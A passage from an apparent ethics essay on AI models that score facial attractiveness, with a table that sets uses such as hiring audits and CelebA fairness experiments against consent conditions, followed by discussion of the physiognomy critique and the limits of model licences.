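| Audit that submits volunteers' photographs to a hiring tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| App that compares an adult user's own pictures | Possible | Possible, with new training data | Yes |
| Fairness experiment on CelebA | Only roughly | No record of any | Yes |
| Scoring job applicants | Possible | Hard to give freely | No |
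| Secretly ranking users by their looks | No | No | No |

Researchers and auditors could accept these terms, though they would need some more money and time. An auditor who wanted to score real applicants would have to ask them first or use volunteers instead. App companies could accept the terms too, although many would have to replace their training data and check users' ages, since a child's agreement isn't enough. Fairness researchers would have to give up CelebA's attractiveness label, but they could test their methods on another attribute.

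Stark and Hutson would probably see the conditions as another set of procedures that makes physiognomy respectable. That is a serious objection to a hiring tool that comes with a consent form, but it is weaker here because the conditions rule out such tools and change what the remaining uses are said to measure.

The conditions are also hard to enforce once a model is published. The licence on MS-Celeb-1M did little to prevent commercial use, and a licence on a beauty-score model might work no better. A developer who takes the conditions seriously could share a model with auditors under contract, or run it as a service for adults, and still refuse to release it publicly.
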